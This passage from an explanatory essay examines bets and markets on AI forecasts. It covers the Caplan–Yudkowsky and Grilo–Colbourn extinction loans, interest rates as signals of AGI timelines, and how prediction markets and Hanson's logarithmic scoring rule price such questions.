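The challenger can also benefit without a bet. DeBoer wrote that he was tired of repeating his points about AI and hoped to "get a little juice" by challenging Alexander. According to TBPN Digest, he then treated Alexander's counteroffer as a retreat. A public challenge may therefore harm a famous person whether they answer it or keep quiet.

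#### The same bet again and again

In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project describes a programme of "bets and bounties" and invites anyone who disagrees with a forecast to bet. Many people responded, and the team was still working through their offers when it described its first two confirmed bets.

The team had also noticed that most of the offers depended mainly on whether AI progress would accelerate enormously in 2027 or 2028. It said it could only bet on that so many times "before it gets boring", so it asked for bets on other things, such as what would happen if the acceleration occurred.

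A team that has already bet on an event has good reason to turn down more bets on it. Ten bets put ten times as much money at risk, but they all win or lose together, so onlookers learn no more about the team's judgement than they would from one. The team would also have to reply to each new opponent and agree on terms and a judge.

The team may have stopped taking bets since then. In 2026, someone who had bet with the team on US economic growth wrote of doing so "back when they were accepting them". But this was one bettor's passing remark, and when the team explained the problem, it described repetitive offers and didn't mention a decision to stop.

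### Three hazards

Christiano thought there was a good chance that betting with Yudkowsky would leave them both worse off socially, and he gave three reasons.

Doing less research saves time but makes a bad bet more likely, because bettors who work quickly can be sure that their position has flaws they haven't noticed. Christiano's estimate for the Olympiad, for example, rose from 4% to 8% after he read past papers. If he had bet against Yudkowsky at 10%, the midpoint between his first estimate and Yudkowsky's 16%, he would have expected to gain 6 cents per dollar of payout. By his later estimate, the expected gain would have been only 2 cents.

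People also find it easier to reproach someone for a mistake than to boast about a win. Suppose a win adds one unit of reputation and a loss takes away two. A bettor then needs a two-in-three chance of winning to break even on reputation. In an evenly matched bet, each side loses half a unit on average, even though the money one side loses goes to the other.

How much a bettor's reputation can gain or lose depends on the opponent. Simon's victory over Ehrlich is still famous, but Caplan wrote on Econlib that it would have been much less impressive against a random person with Ehrlich's views. Caplan therefore prefers to bet against famous people. Famous people have reason to avoid betting against unknown bloggers, since winning would earn them very little and losing would be embarrassing.

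Christiano's third hazard was adverse selection, which an open offer makes worse because anyone can accept it. Suppose Tom offers to sell the lorry contract for 25 cents to whoever wants it, and still thinks that it is worth 10. If a trip is coming, people at the lorry company may know, so he puts the chance that somebody accepts at 60%. If no trip is coming, he puts it at 15%. When somebody accepts, the probability of a trip should rise in his mind from 10% to

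0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 31%.

He has just sold for 25 cents something he should now value at 31 cents. Before posting an open offer, he should ask what he would believe if a stranger accepted it within the hour.

### Does the public get its money's worth?

The break-even payout is based only on the bettors' money, but their readers also get two precise forecasts and, later, a result. One of deBoer's readers wanted him and Alexander to write down their conditions for this reason, and didn't care whether they staked anything.

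If two bettors spend a total of ten hours, worth $1,000, on a bet and 2,000 readers each learn something worth 50 cents, the benefit to readers equals the value of the bettors' time. The Olympiad bet had no money at stake, so only benefits like this could justify it. Christiano said that the forecast had been quite hard to arrive at and that he didn't expect it to be very useful in the end.

A bet also takes up readers' time. If 2,000 people each spend five minutes on it, that adds up to 167 hours, far more than the two bettors spend. The public benefit is a strong argument for a first bet on a question where informed people differ widely, but a weak one for the eleventh bet on whether AI progress will accelerate sharply in 2027, or for a bet between two people whose estimates differ by 2 percentage points.

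Bets would be more useful to the public if bettors also gave their reasons, and Long Bets already requires its predictors to publish an argument. Readers can check an argument immediately, while the result may be years away and mostly luck. But a good argument may take longer to write than the bet took to negotiate, so requiring one for every bet would keep out people who have a well-considered probability but little time. Reasons are worth requesting, particularly from someone who is campaigning for a policy, but others can still score a forecast without them.

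### Ways to spend less

A minimum stake is the most direct protection against bets that aren't worth the time. Someone who expects their probability estimates to differ from challengers' by about 20 percentage points, and to spend five hours on each bet, could refuse any payout below $5,000. This would keep out most people who only want attention, but also most people who have a serious disagreement and little money. On Econlib, a reader told Caplan that only bets of $25,000 or more would show real conviction. Caplan replied that even small sums deterred more than 95% of the people who disagreed with him, partly because many spouses disapprove of betting. The reader suggested that higher stakes might attract professional gamblers instead. This would make opponents easier to find, but they would be much better than academics at spotting bad odds.

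The AI Futures Project's bounties are a better way to get useful criticism than bets. The team offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its mind on something that would have made the scenario substantially different. A critic who is 70% sure of winning an even $100 bet expects to gain $40, possibly years later. The same critic could earn $100 by pointing out the error, without risking money or negotiating odds.

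Standard terms save people hours of drafting. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, for example, fixed the odds in advance and let anyone choose one of two deadlines. But a bad threshold spoils every bet that uses it, and Barnett lost to both of his opponents because of the same list. Standard paperwork carries less risk. For the €10,000 bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo approached three organizations and two online groups looking for a donor for an arrangement that would have saved income tax, but found nobody. A related post offers a legal template that later bettors could reuse for a conditional gift deed, which is a signed promise to give money if a stated event occurs.

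Agreeing on an arbiter reduces arguments between the bettors but leaves the arbiter with the work of deciding. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sets out a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, on what AI will be able to do. (He is not the Marcus who bet with Remmelt.) The judges may consult whomever they like and take months to decide. If nobody has attempted a task, they may have to judge whether an AI system could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. That is a fair way to treat abilities that no company has tried to demonstrate, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers, so bettors who want this kind of judgement should pay for it out of the pot.

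Pointing challengers to an existing market takes the least time and attention. After deBoer's challenge, 153 people traded on his terms on Manifold, although Alexander had never accepted them. Manifold also lists the conditions separately, so users can trade on the one they dispute without negotiating over the other 16. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* let anyone trade on Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast without asking them for another bet.

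A market can't fully replace a named opponent. A pundit who answers a challenge with "Go and trade on Manifold" risks nothing if they hold no position there, and play money lowers the stakes further. The answer should at least include a price, such as "I would buy no at anything up to 80 cents". If no market exists, a shared list of questions can serve some of the same purpose. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited its readers to predict that year's benchmark scores, AI revenues and public opinion, which let it collect many people's forecasts without writing a contract for each.

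A fixed betting budget is probably the best policy for someone who gets many challenges. It might allow 20 hours and $2,000 a year, with preference for questions the person hasn't already bet on. The person has to publish the budget before the challenges arrive and keep a public list of the bets that have used it up, or it becomes an excuse for dodging difficult challenges. After the hours run out, the person can still answer an offer with a probability. "I'd say 15%, and I'm not taking more bets this year" takes a minute to write, and readers can score the 15% later.

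## Bets on distant dates, a transformed economy or extinction

Nora and Tom's bet ends in 2030, when the winner will probably still be able to spend the money. Someone who bets on AGI can't count on that. The stakes may sit unused for decades, the winner may have little use for money in an economy that AI has transformed, or there may be no one left to collect because AI has killed everyone.

### Money tied up for years

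In the 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, takers had to put up $3 to win $1. A reader complained that a winning taker would have locked up money for eight years to earn 33%, or less than 4% a year. If both sides had set their stakes aside, even a taker certain of winning could probably have earned more from shares.

Gwern's calculation for Long Bets showed the same problem, since a bettor had to be 73% sure of winning a ten-year bet to do better than holding shares. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* assumes that the foundation's fund earns the same 7% a year as shares before the foundation takes its cut, which lowers the figure only to about 66%. Two people who each gave themselves a 60% chance of winning would both expect to do better by buying shares instead.

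The cost of setting stakes aside grows quickly with time. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky runs through 2044. If they had put their combined $6,000 into an account that paid no interest, and shares returned 5% a year for 20 years, they would have given up about $9,900 in growth to protect the pot. Exchanges have the same problem, because traders value payouts less when they are years away.

Bettors usually avoid tying up their stakes by keeping the money until the bet ends. The parties to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* made what they call an honour commitment, so they can keep $300,000 invested in the meantime. At 5% a year, that would earn them about $130,000 by early 2034. However, they bear the risk for more than seven years that the loser won't pay.

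### What is a dollar worth after AGI?

Suppose Nora bets $100 at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035, and thinks a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to her once it does. The $100 she could win would then be worth $25 to her, but she would lose a full $100 if AGI didn't arrive in time, so she needs an 80% chance of AGI to break even.

| Value of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar otherwise | Chance of AGI at which an even bet breaks even |
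|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% |

If Tom values money the same way, he would take the other side even if he thought AGI was 75% likely, because he would be paying her with dollars he no longer cared much about. An even bet between them would therefore be weak evidence of whether either expects AGI. They can correct for this by changing the odds. If Tom puts up $400 against her $100, the break-even chance goes back to 50%, but no odds are good enough for someone who thinks money will be worthless.

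Money can also become more valuable. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If AI quadrupled world output and Karnofsky's income rose in step, the $5,000 he would win from Caplan would be worth about as much to him as $1,250 is now. If output and his income halved, it would be worth as much as $10,000. Since he would lose $1,000 in an unchanged economy, he would need a 44% chance of winning to break even if a win could come only with the boom, and a 9% chance if it could come only with the slump.

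Adjusting a payout for inflation doesn't solve this problem, since the winner may no longer need much of what the money can buy. The growth bet settles early, which reduces the problem because the economy might still be recognizable when the money is due. MacAskill also won't keep the money if he wins. Moll will instead give $40,000 to a charity of Moll's choice that works on AI safety or on reducing similar risks.

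#### Kokotajlo and Grilo

People disagree about whether such a donation would still do any good. In 2020 Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gave about a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a point of no return, after which people could do little about how AI turns out. Money was valuable to him only before that point, so a bet that paid later was worth roughly nothing to him at any odds. Even if someone offered to pay him in advance, he would be better off with an ordinary low-interest loan.

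He added that he didn't need money much, since knowledge and capable colleagues are hard to buy. He suggested trading behaviour instead. Someone with longer timelines would act for five years as if his shorter ones were right, and then he would act as if theirs were. Such a deal would give him help while he thought it mattered, but would be much harder to check than a payment.

Grilo later offered people with short timelines an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on whether a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI would resolve by the end of 2028. When Kokotajlo repeated his objection, Grilo replied that the payout would keep its purchasing power, which is what matters to someone who plans to donate it. He argued that donors should move money between years, and between possible futures, until an extra dollar does equal good in all of them. A donation after superintelligence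 would then do as much good as any other. He thought people could still find good uses for money at that point, even if only by giving it to AI systems.

Kokotajlo answered that charitable spending is nowhere near that efficient. He expected people to have already made most of the important decisions about AI safety by the time Metaculus users agreed that superintelligence existed. He asked whether Grilo would take a similar bet on nuclear war if he thought it 60% likely within three years.

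Grilo also suggested setting a later deadline. Someone who is 60% sure of winning by the later date, has an 80% chance of being paid after a win, and will certainly pay after a loss can expect to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. A later deadline can offset a moderate discount like this one, but someone who values their winnings at a tenth of their present worth would need a date by which they were 91% sure of superintelligence, and the bet would no longer test whether they expect it soon.

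Kokotajlo is right that constant purchasing power doesn't make money equally useful over time. Grilo's rule describes how donors should spend, but a bettor has to plan around what donors actually do. Still, anyone who expects AGI can use this objection to turn down every bet, and paying them in advance is a way to find out whether they mean it.

### A loan in place of a bet

Caplan (2017) announced a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017, after sending him $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan's advance payment lets Yudkowsky, the pessimist, use the money before the end of the world, when winnings would become worthless.

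Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan prints them in full in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, but not if they just build one and release it. If either man dies before the bet is settled, his heirs take over. The announcement of the bet had to mention that Yudkowsky, who had Caplan's betting record in mind, was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

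We can estimate the probability of extinction that the loan implies by comparing it with a loan that carries no such risk. We assume a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 2%.

1. Over 13 years, $100 grows to 100 × 1.02^13, or about $129.
2. If the chance of extinction is *p*, Caplan can expect to get back 200(1 − *p*) dollars.
3. He breaks even when 200(1 − *p*) = 129, which gives *p* = 35%.

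On this calculation, Caplan puts the chance of extinction below 35% and Yudkowsky puts it above. But the calculation wrongly treats the $129 as money that Caplan would have in any event, when his savings would also be useless if everyone were dead. If he would otherwise have invested the $100, he only needs to compare the futures in which he survives, and in those $200 is better than $129 however likely extinction is. The 35% threshold applies to a lender who would otherwise have spent the $100 in 2017 and who thinks an extra $29 is fair compensation for waiting.

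The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky. If he could have borrowed $100 elsewhere at 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of $200, which is better for him whatever he thinks about AI. Caplan himself described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

Caplan's 2026 bet with Greg Colburn doubles his money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year. The same three steps give a break-even chance of extinction of about 46%.

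### €10,000 on surviving 2027

Colburn is apparently the Greg Colbourn who had already made a much larger bet of this kind with Grilo. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* sets out the terms. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they have to pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organization Grilo chooses, by default the animal charity The Humane League. The payment is due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

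Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year over the next decade, and wanted more money for animal welfare. In shares returning 5% a year, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000. To match that, he needed to expect to receive 60% of the €20,000, and he expected 90%. Since he considered extinction almost impossible, the 90% reflected how likely he thought Colbourn was to pay.

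Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it would probably kill everyone. He gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which made his expected repayment €10,000 after inflation, the same amount PauseAI had received. He also hoped that risky investments would more than double his own money if the world survived. Most importantly, he thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028.

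Colbourn put up no collateral. He had looked at several ways to guarantee larger bets, up to $250,000, and found problems with all of them. He could pledge a house, but had been told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An escrow account needs a third party whom both sides trust. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and releases it automatically, would have to hold much more than the debt in case the currency crashed. So Grilo has only Colbourn's reputation to rely on. One reader pointed out that someone who expects to die within four years has little reason to protect a reputation or keep money for a debt. Grilo thought the risk from AI would look much the same in 2027 as in 2024, so he expected Colbourn to still care about paying.

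Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, called it a bad bet for Colbourn, saying he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income. He could get a loan secured on cryptocurrency at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. Over three and two-thirds years, he would owe €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, both less than €20,000 plus inflation.

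#### Paying to be believed

Colbourn said he bet mainly to signal that he was serious and to challenge people who were sure AI posed no near-term danger. He thought a smaller sum would have attracted less attention. He had hoped to bet against someone hostile to his concerns, because a bet with a fellow donor impresses fewer people. Helm-Burger gave a similar reason for accepting Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet and didn't ask for payment in advance.

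A critic in the same discussion objected that people who lose money on purpose to promote a cause make it harder to infer anyone's beliefs from their bets. The objection is fair when applied to the odds, because if Colbourn was willing to pay several thousand euros more than an ordinary loan would cost, nobody can work out from the bet's terms how likely he thought extinction was. But few people would risk €20,000 to publicize a danger they thought was imaginary, so the bet is decent evidence that he is sincere.

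### The borrower who keeps enough to repay

Simon Lermen, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has a more basic objection to these loans. If the borrower spends the money, they may be unable to repay it, so the lender has little reason to agree. But a borrower who keeps enough to repay gains nothing, because they have to leave twice the original sum untouched until the deadline. Yudkowsky similarly told Colbourn that instead of locking up €20,000 to get €10,000 for PauseAI, a donor could give PauseAI €10,000 of that money.

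This objection is strong when the borrower has cash, but weaker when the repayment will come from something the borrower can't spend now, such as future wages or a house that would take a year to sell. The loan then lets the borrower spend sooner, which is useful to someone who expects the world to end. But future wages and unsold houses are poor security, so the lender still has to trust the borrower.

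Caplan thinks people who really fear AI doom should borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and he says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. How much they should borrow depends on how sure they are. Suppose a woman divides her money between the years before 2030 and the years after, cares equally about both periods, and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of her spending. Without a risk of extinction, she should spend half her money before 2030. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she won't live to see the later years, she should spend 1/(1 + 0.7) of her money before 2030, or 59%, which is a modest increase. At a 90% chance she should spend 91%, so Caplan's argument has some force against people who are nearly certain of doom.

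Lermen proposes betting on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new AI data centres. The pessimist bets that the policy will pass, and so gets paid in a world where she will probably live to use the money. Suppose she gives a moratorium a 10% chance, and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving with one and 40% without. For a contract that pays $1 if it passes, she can afford a price *q* at which

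0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9 × 0.4 × *q*,

which is 20 cents. She would pay twice what she thinks the contract is worth on its own. That makes the bet attractive to her and confusing to everyone else, since her price reveals neither her forecast about the moratorium nor her fear of extinction. Readers also doubted whether money would be most useful after a victory. For someone trying to prevent extinction, it might do more good when a policy had narrowly failed and a second attempt could succeed.

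### Settling every two years

Besiroglu suggested paying out on changes of opinion so that nobody has to wait for the event. His example in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022) used five-year periods, and he and Barnett later offered takers of their bet a version with two-year contracts. It works like this:

1. The bettors agree on odds and stakes for a distant event.
2. After two years, each privately reports a current probability to an intermediary, who announces both figures at once.
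3. Either bettor can now end the bet. They settle at the average of the two reports, and whoever has gained from the move since the original odds collects the difference.
4. Each must accept a further bet at the probability they have just reported, on whichever side the opponent chooses.
5. If neither ends the bet, they repeat the process every two years until the event is decided.

Suppose Nora buys 1,000 contracts from Tom at 25 cents. Each pays $1 if driverless lorries carry half of Europe's road freight by 2050. Two years later, after a run of successful routes, Nora reports a probability of 50% and Tom reports 20%. They settle at the average, 35 cents, so Tom pays her 10 cents per contract, or $100 in total, 22 years before the deadline.

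The compulsory follow-up bet is meant to discourage false reports. If Nora claimed 90%, the average would rise to 55% and she would collect $300. But Tom could then make her buy new contracts at 90 cents each, when she thinks they are worth 50. With 500 contracts, she would expect to lose $200, the same amount she gained by lying. Besiroglu wanted follow-up bets to be a "non-trivial fraction" of the original, but in this example they must be more than half its size to make lying unprofitable. Even then, the reward for lying comes immediately, while the penalty may come much later.

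One commenter, MichaelStJules, noticed that one bettor can owe the other money even if neither has changed their mind. For example, if Nora and Tom agree on a price of 15 cents and later still give estimates of 40% and 10%, the average is 25% and Tom owes Nora 10 cents per contract. Bettors can avoid this by starting at the midpoint of their honest estimates. Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that opponents who think each other irrational will move towards the truth without new evidence, and recommended betting on short-term events instead.

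Besiroglu's procedure frees the money early, and someone who expects AGI can collect before the economy changes. A pessimist can even collect before extinction, unless the disaster comes without warning or the sceptic stays calm until the end. Barnett and Besiroglu ended their own bets early simply by conceding.

### Interest rates as an indirect bet

Anyone who buys a 30-year government bond is making a loan like Caplan's. If AI kills everyone, or makes everyone so rich that money hardly matters, the repayment will be of little or no use. Investors who expect either outcome should therefore demand a higher interest rate. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using real interest rates to forecast when such AI will arrive. They call AI transformative if it raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and also consider AI that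 causes extinction.

A standard formula shows the logic. In its simplest form, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in spending, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

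Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than data points. The researchers got similar results in 89 countries using real rates calculated from forecasters' inflation expectations.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a stronger claim. In May 2023 the real rate was 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, and the paper calls the one-year figure "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. But a one-year bond pays out long before those 20 years are over, so its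 rate is almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive within them.

The 30-year rate is more relevant, though it rules out less than it seems to. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that bond prices can't be used to tell whether investors expect extinction ("doom") or unlimited abundance ("bliss"), because money is useless after either. If investors think there is a chance *p* of one or the other within 30 years, the 30-year rate should rise by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

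| Chance of doom or bliss within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A real rate of 1.6% is very hard to reconcile with a 90% chance and somewhat hard to reconcile with a 50% chance. It is compatible with 10%, and perhaps with 25%.

#### Replies

The most common reply is that traders have never thought about the question. Prices reflect only what traders have considered, and the few investors who expect AGI soon may not control enough money to move the bond market. Critics cite early 2020, when careful observers saw a pandemic coming weeks before share prices fell. These critics accept one of Chow and colleagues' two explanations, that markets are inefficient. Their argument means that low interest rates are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

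Other economists dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings medical treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people may want to save for them. People may also expect the economy to boom without expecting to benefit. A worker who thinks AI will take her job has good reason to save more.

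Two models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, show how much AGI's effect on interest rates depends on the assumptions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households' wealth determines how much AI labour they will control. Once the technology arrives and growth reaches 30%, interest rates settle at about 35%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of his later model, in which households differ from one another. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Anyone using bond yields to predict when AGI will arrive would therefore get opposite answers from the two models.

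#### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 AI release dates in 2023 and 2024, and were still down 15 trading days after the release. Yields should have risen if investors saw each new model as a step towards explosive growth or extinction. The fall began before the release dates, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

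By their calculation, the average release either cut the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points or lowered expected growth. Over fifteen releases, cuts of that size add up to about 2 points, so investors would have had to begin 2023 putting the yearly chance at 2% or more, or about 45% over 30 years. The first explanation therefore looks doubtful, because such a high chance is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. Some of the periods overlap, so the true total may be smaller, but other news probably explains part of the fall.

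Later researchers have taken the pattern seriously but have not agreed on its cause. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the estimated falls as robust. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether lower growth expectations fully explain the falls.

#### Share prices

The shares of AI companies are harder to interpret, though they might seem a more direct bet on AI. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth should raise future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction lowers share prices further. Andrews and Farboodi add that AI companies can become very profitable by doing existing work slightly more cheaply, without much effect on growth. A sharp rise in share prices therefore doesn't show whether AGI is five or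 fifty years away.

Someone who accepts Chow and colleagues' argument and expects AGI soon can bet against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its value if its yield rises from 2% to 3%. As with Besiroglu's contracts, the bettor profits when other people change their minds, which could be years before AGI. But if Maresca's later model is right, the bettor could be correct about AGI and still lose money.

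## How prediction markets price a technology question

A prediction market contract pays out on one stated event, so its price is much easier to connect with a particular forecast than a bond yield, which responds to inflation, government borrowing and many other things besides AI. Reading the price as a probability still takes some care.

If an exchange lists Nora's $1 lorry contract, she can buy it without finding Tom or haggling with him over odds. The exchange holds the money from both sides, so she has to trust the exchange instead of Tom.

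She can also sell before the market resolves. If she buys at 25 cents and the price reaches 40 cents in 2028, she can take the 15-cent profit and leave the last two years of risk to the buyer. Besiroglu's settlements every two years do something similar, but only if both bettors cooperate.

The odds in a private bet are fixed when the bettors sign it, whereas a market price changes as traders learn more. *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, a survey of the research, concludes that prices quickly reflect new information. In March 2026, a contract on whether the Chinese company DeepSeek would release its V4 model by the end of the month rose 36 percentage points in 24 hours, from under 5%, according to PredictMarketCap's *AI race prediction markets*.

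Traders can usually hide their names from other traders. Anonymity suits people who have an informed view but don't want to defend it in public or risk embarrassment. It also protects traders' reputations when their forecasts are wrong, and it helps people who trade on secrets. The journalist Rocket Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 between them when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

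### Following one order

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two exchanges with most of the AI contracts discussed here, use order books. An order book is a list of the offers that traders have posted and nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the book for the lorry contract looks like this when Nora arrives:

| Offers to sell "yes" | Offers to buy "yes" |
|---|---|
| 200 contracts at 27 cents | 150 contracts at 23 cents |
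| 200 contracts at 29 cents | 400 contracts at 20 cents |
| 300 contracts at 32 cents | |

She orders 500 contracts at up to 32 cents each. The exchange fills her order from the cheapest offer upwards, so she gets 200 at 27 cents, 200 at 29 and 100 at 32. She pays $144, an average of 28.8 cents each.

The seller at 27 cents may not own any contracts, and could be someone like Tom, who is offering to pay 73 cents for "no". The exchange takes 27 cents from Nora and 73 cents from Tom, then gives her a "yes" contract and him a "no" contract. It acts like the bank in Hanson's rain example, and it always holds the full dollar it will have to pay out.

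After Nora's order, the best remaining offers are to sell at 32 cents and to buy at 23. The gap between them is the spread. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) notes that people usually take the midpoint of the spread as the implied probability. Here the midpoint is 27.5 cents, although the last trade was at 32. If Nora changed her mind a minute later, she could sell only 150 contracts at 23 cents and the other 350 at 20. She would get back $104.50 and lose more than a quarter of her money, even though nothing about the lorries had changed.

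She could have posted an offer to buy at 26 cents and waited. She would have paid less if anyone had accepted, but the offer would also have shown other traders what she thought. Chen and Pennock point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that this discourages people from posting offers in a market with few traders, because they would reveal information with little chance of benefiting. Other traders then stay away because there are no offers to accept, and trading may never start.

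### Hanson's logarithmic rule

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) describes Hanson's remedy, a program that always offers to trade. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to whatever happened. In Hanson's version, anyone may replace the current forecast with their own if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score and receive their own. The intermediate payments cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts, however many people trade.

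In practice the program sells contracts. If traders hold *q*₁ contracts on the first outcome, *q*₂ on the second and so on, it keeps track of a cost

*C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises *C*. The current price of contract *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*. A larger *b* means that traders have to buy more contracts to move the price.

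Take a market with two outcomes and *b* = 100:

1. Nobody holds any contracts yet. *C* is 100 ln 2, or $69.31, and each contract costs 50 cents.
2. A trader thinks the chance of "yes" is 60%, so she buys until the price reaches 60 cents. This takes 100 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 40.5 contracts.
3. *C* is now 100 ln 2.5, or $91.63. She pays the difference, $22.31, which is about 55 cents per contract.
4. If the event happens, she collects $40.55 and is $18.23 ahead. If it doesn't, she loses her $22.31.

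The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price almost to $1 and turn out to be right, but the loss can't exceed 100 ln 2, or about $69.

#### What the subsidy buys

If the trader's 60% is correct, she expects to gain $2.01. At the $100 an hour used earlier, that pays for just over a minute of her time. For the same correction to pay for five hours of research, *b* would have to be about 25,000, and the sponsor would have to risk losing about $17,000. A sponsor who sets *b* at 100 will get opinions that people already have, but can't expect anyone to do new research.

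The subsidy also gets around Milgrom and Stokey's argument that rational people won't trade, because traders as a group can expect to gain at the sponsor's expense. In Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, Hanson calls this an "information prize" and regrets that most interest has gone to markets where hobbyists are supposed to supply forecasts for free. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor pays nothing if nobody changes the starting price.

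Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes the expected cost by starting the market at their own estimate. If an unlikely outcome starts at 10%, with *b* still at 100, the expected loss is at most $32.50, but the actual loss could reach $230 if that outcome happens. The possible loss also grows with the number of outcomes. In a market on 25 companies that all start at the same price, the sponsor could lose 100 ln 25, or $322.

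Chen and Pennock prove that, within a broad class of pricing formulas, none can make large trades easier than another at every price if both have the same maximum loss. Hanson's rule makes large trades easy near 50 cents. Chen and Pennock propose a formula that does better than Hanson's near $0 and $1, which might suit questions about unlikely technologies.

Hanson's rule could also be used to price combinations of answers to questions like deBoer's 17 conditions. Manifold priced each condition separately, so its prices didn't show how strongly traders thought the conditions were linked. One market could cover all 131,072 combinations of the 17 answers, and Hanson shows that for the same *b* its maximum expected cost is no higher than that of the 17 separate markets. Someone could then bet on high unemployment given a stock market crash without changing the price of a crash. However, computing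 the prices can take impractically long when there are many combinations.

The Delphi market uses the logarithmic market scoring rule for bets on which AI model will win, according to Gensyn's *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)*. Manifold also has an automated market maker, but it uses a different formula.

### When is a price not a probability?

The economist Charles Manski objected in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) that nobody had shown why a contract's price should equal traders' average belief. He assumed that traders care only about expected profit, that each stakes a whole budget, and that budget size is unrelated to belief.

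Suppose a "yes" contract costs 75 cents and a "no" contract costs 25 cents. Both sides must hold the same number of contracts, so three quarters of the money is on "yes". If traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, three quarters of the traders think the chance is above 75%. The price doesn't show how far above or below 75% each trader's belief is, so the average belief across all traders could be anything from 56% to 94%.

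The uncertainty is large for long shots too. At a price of 10 cents, nine traders in ten think the chance is below 10%. If those nine put it just below 10% and the tenth is certain that the event will happen, the average is almost 19%. If the nine think the event is impossible and the tenth puts the chance just above 10%, the average is about 1%. A 10-cent price on AGI could therefore come from traders who broadly agree, or from mostly sceptics and a few people who are sure it will happen. Manski suggested asking people for their probabilities directly, perhaps with payments for accuracy.

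Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone stakes everything whenever a price looks slightly wrong. In their main model, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys

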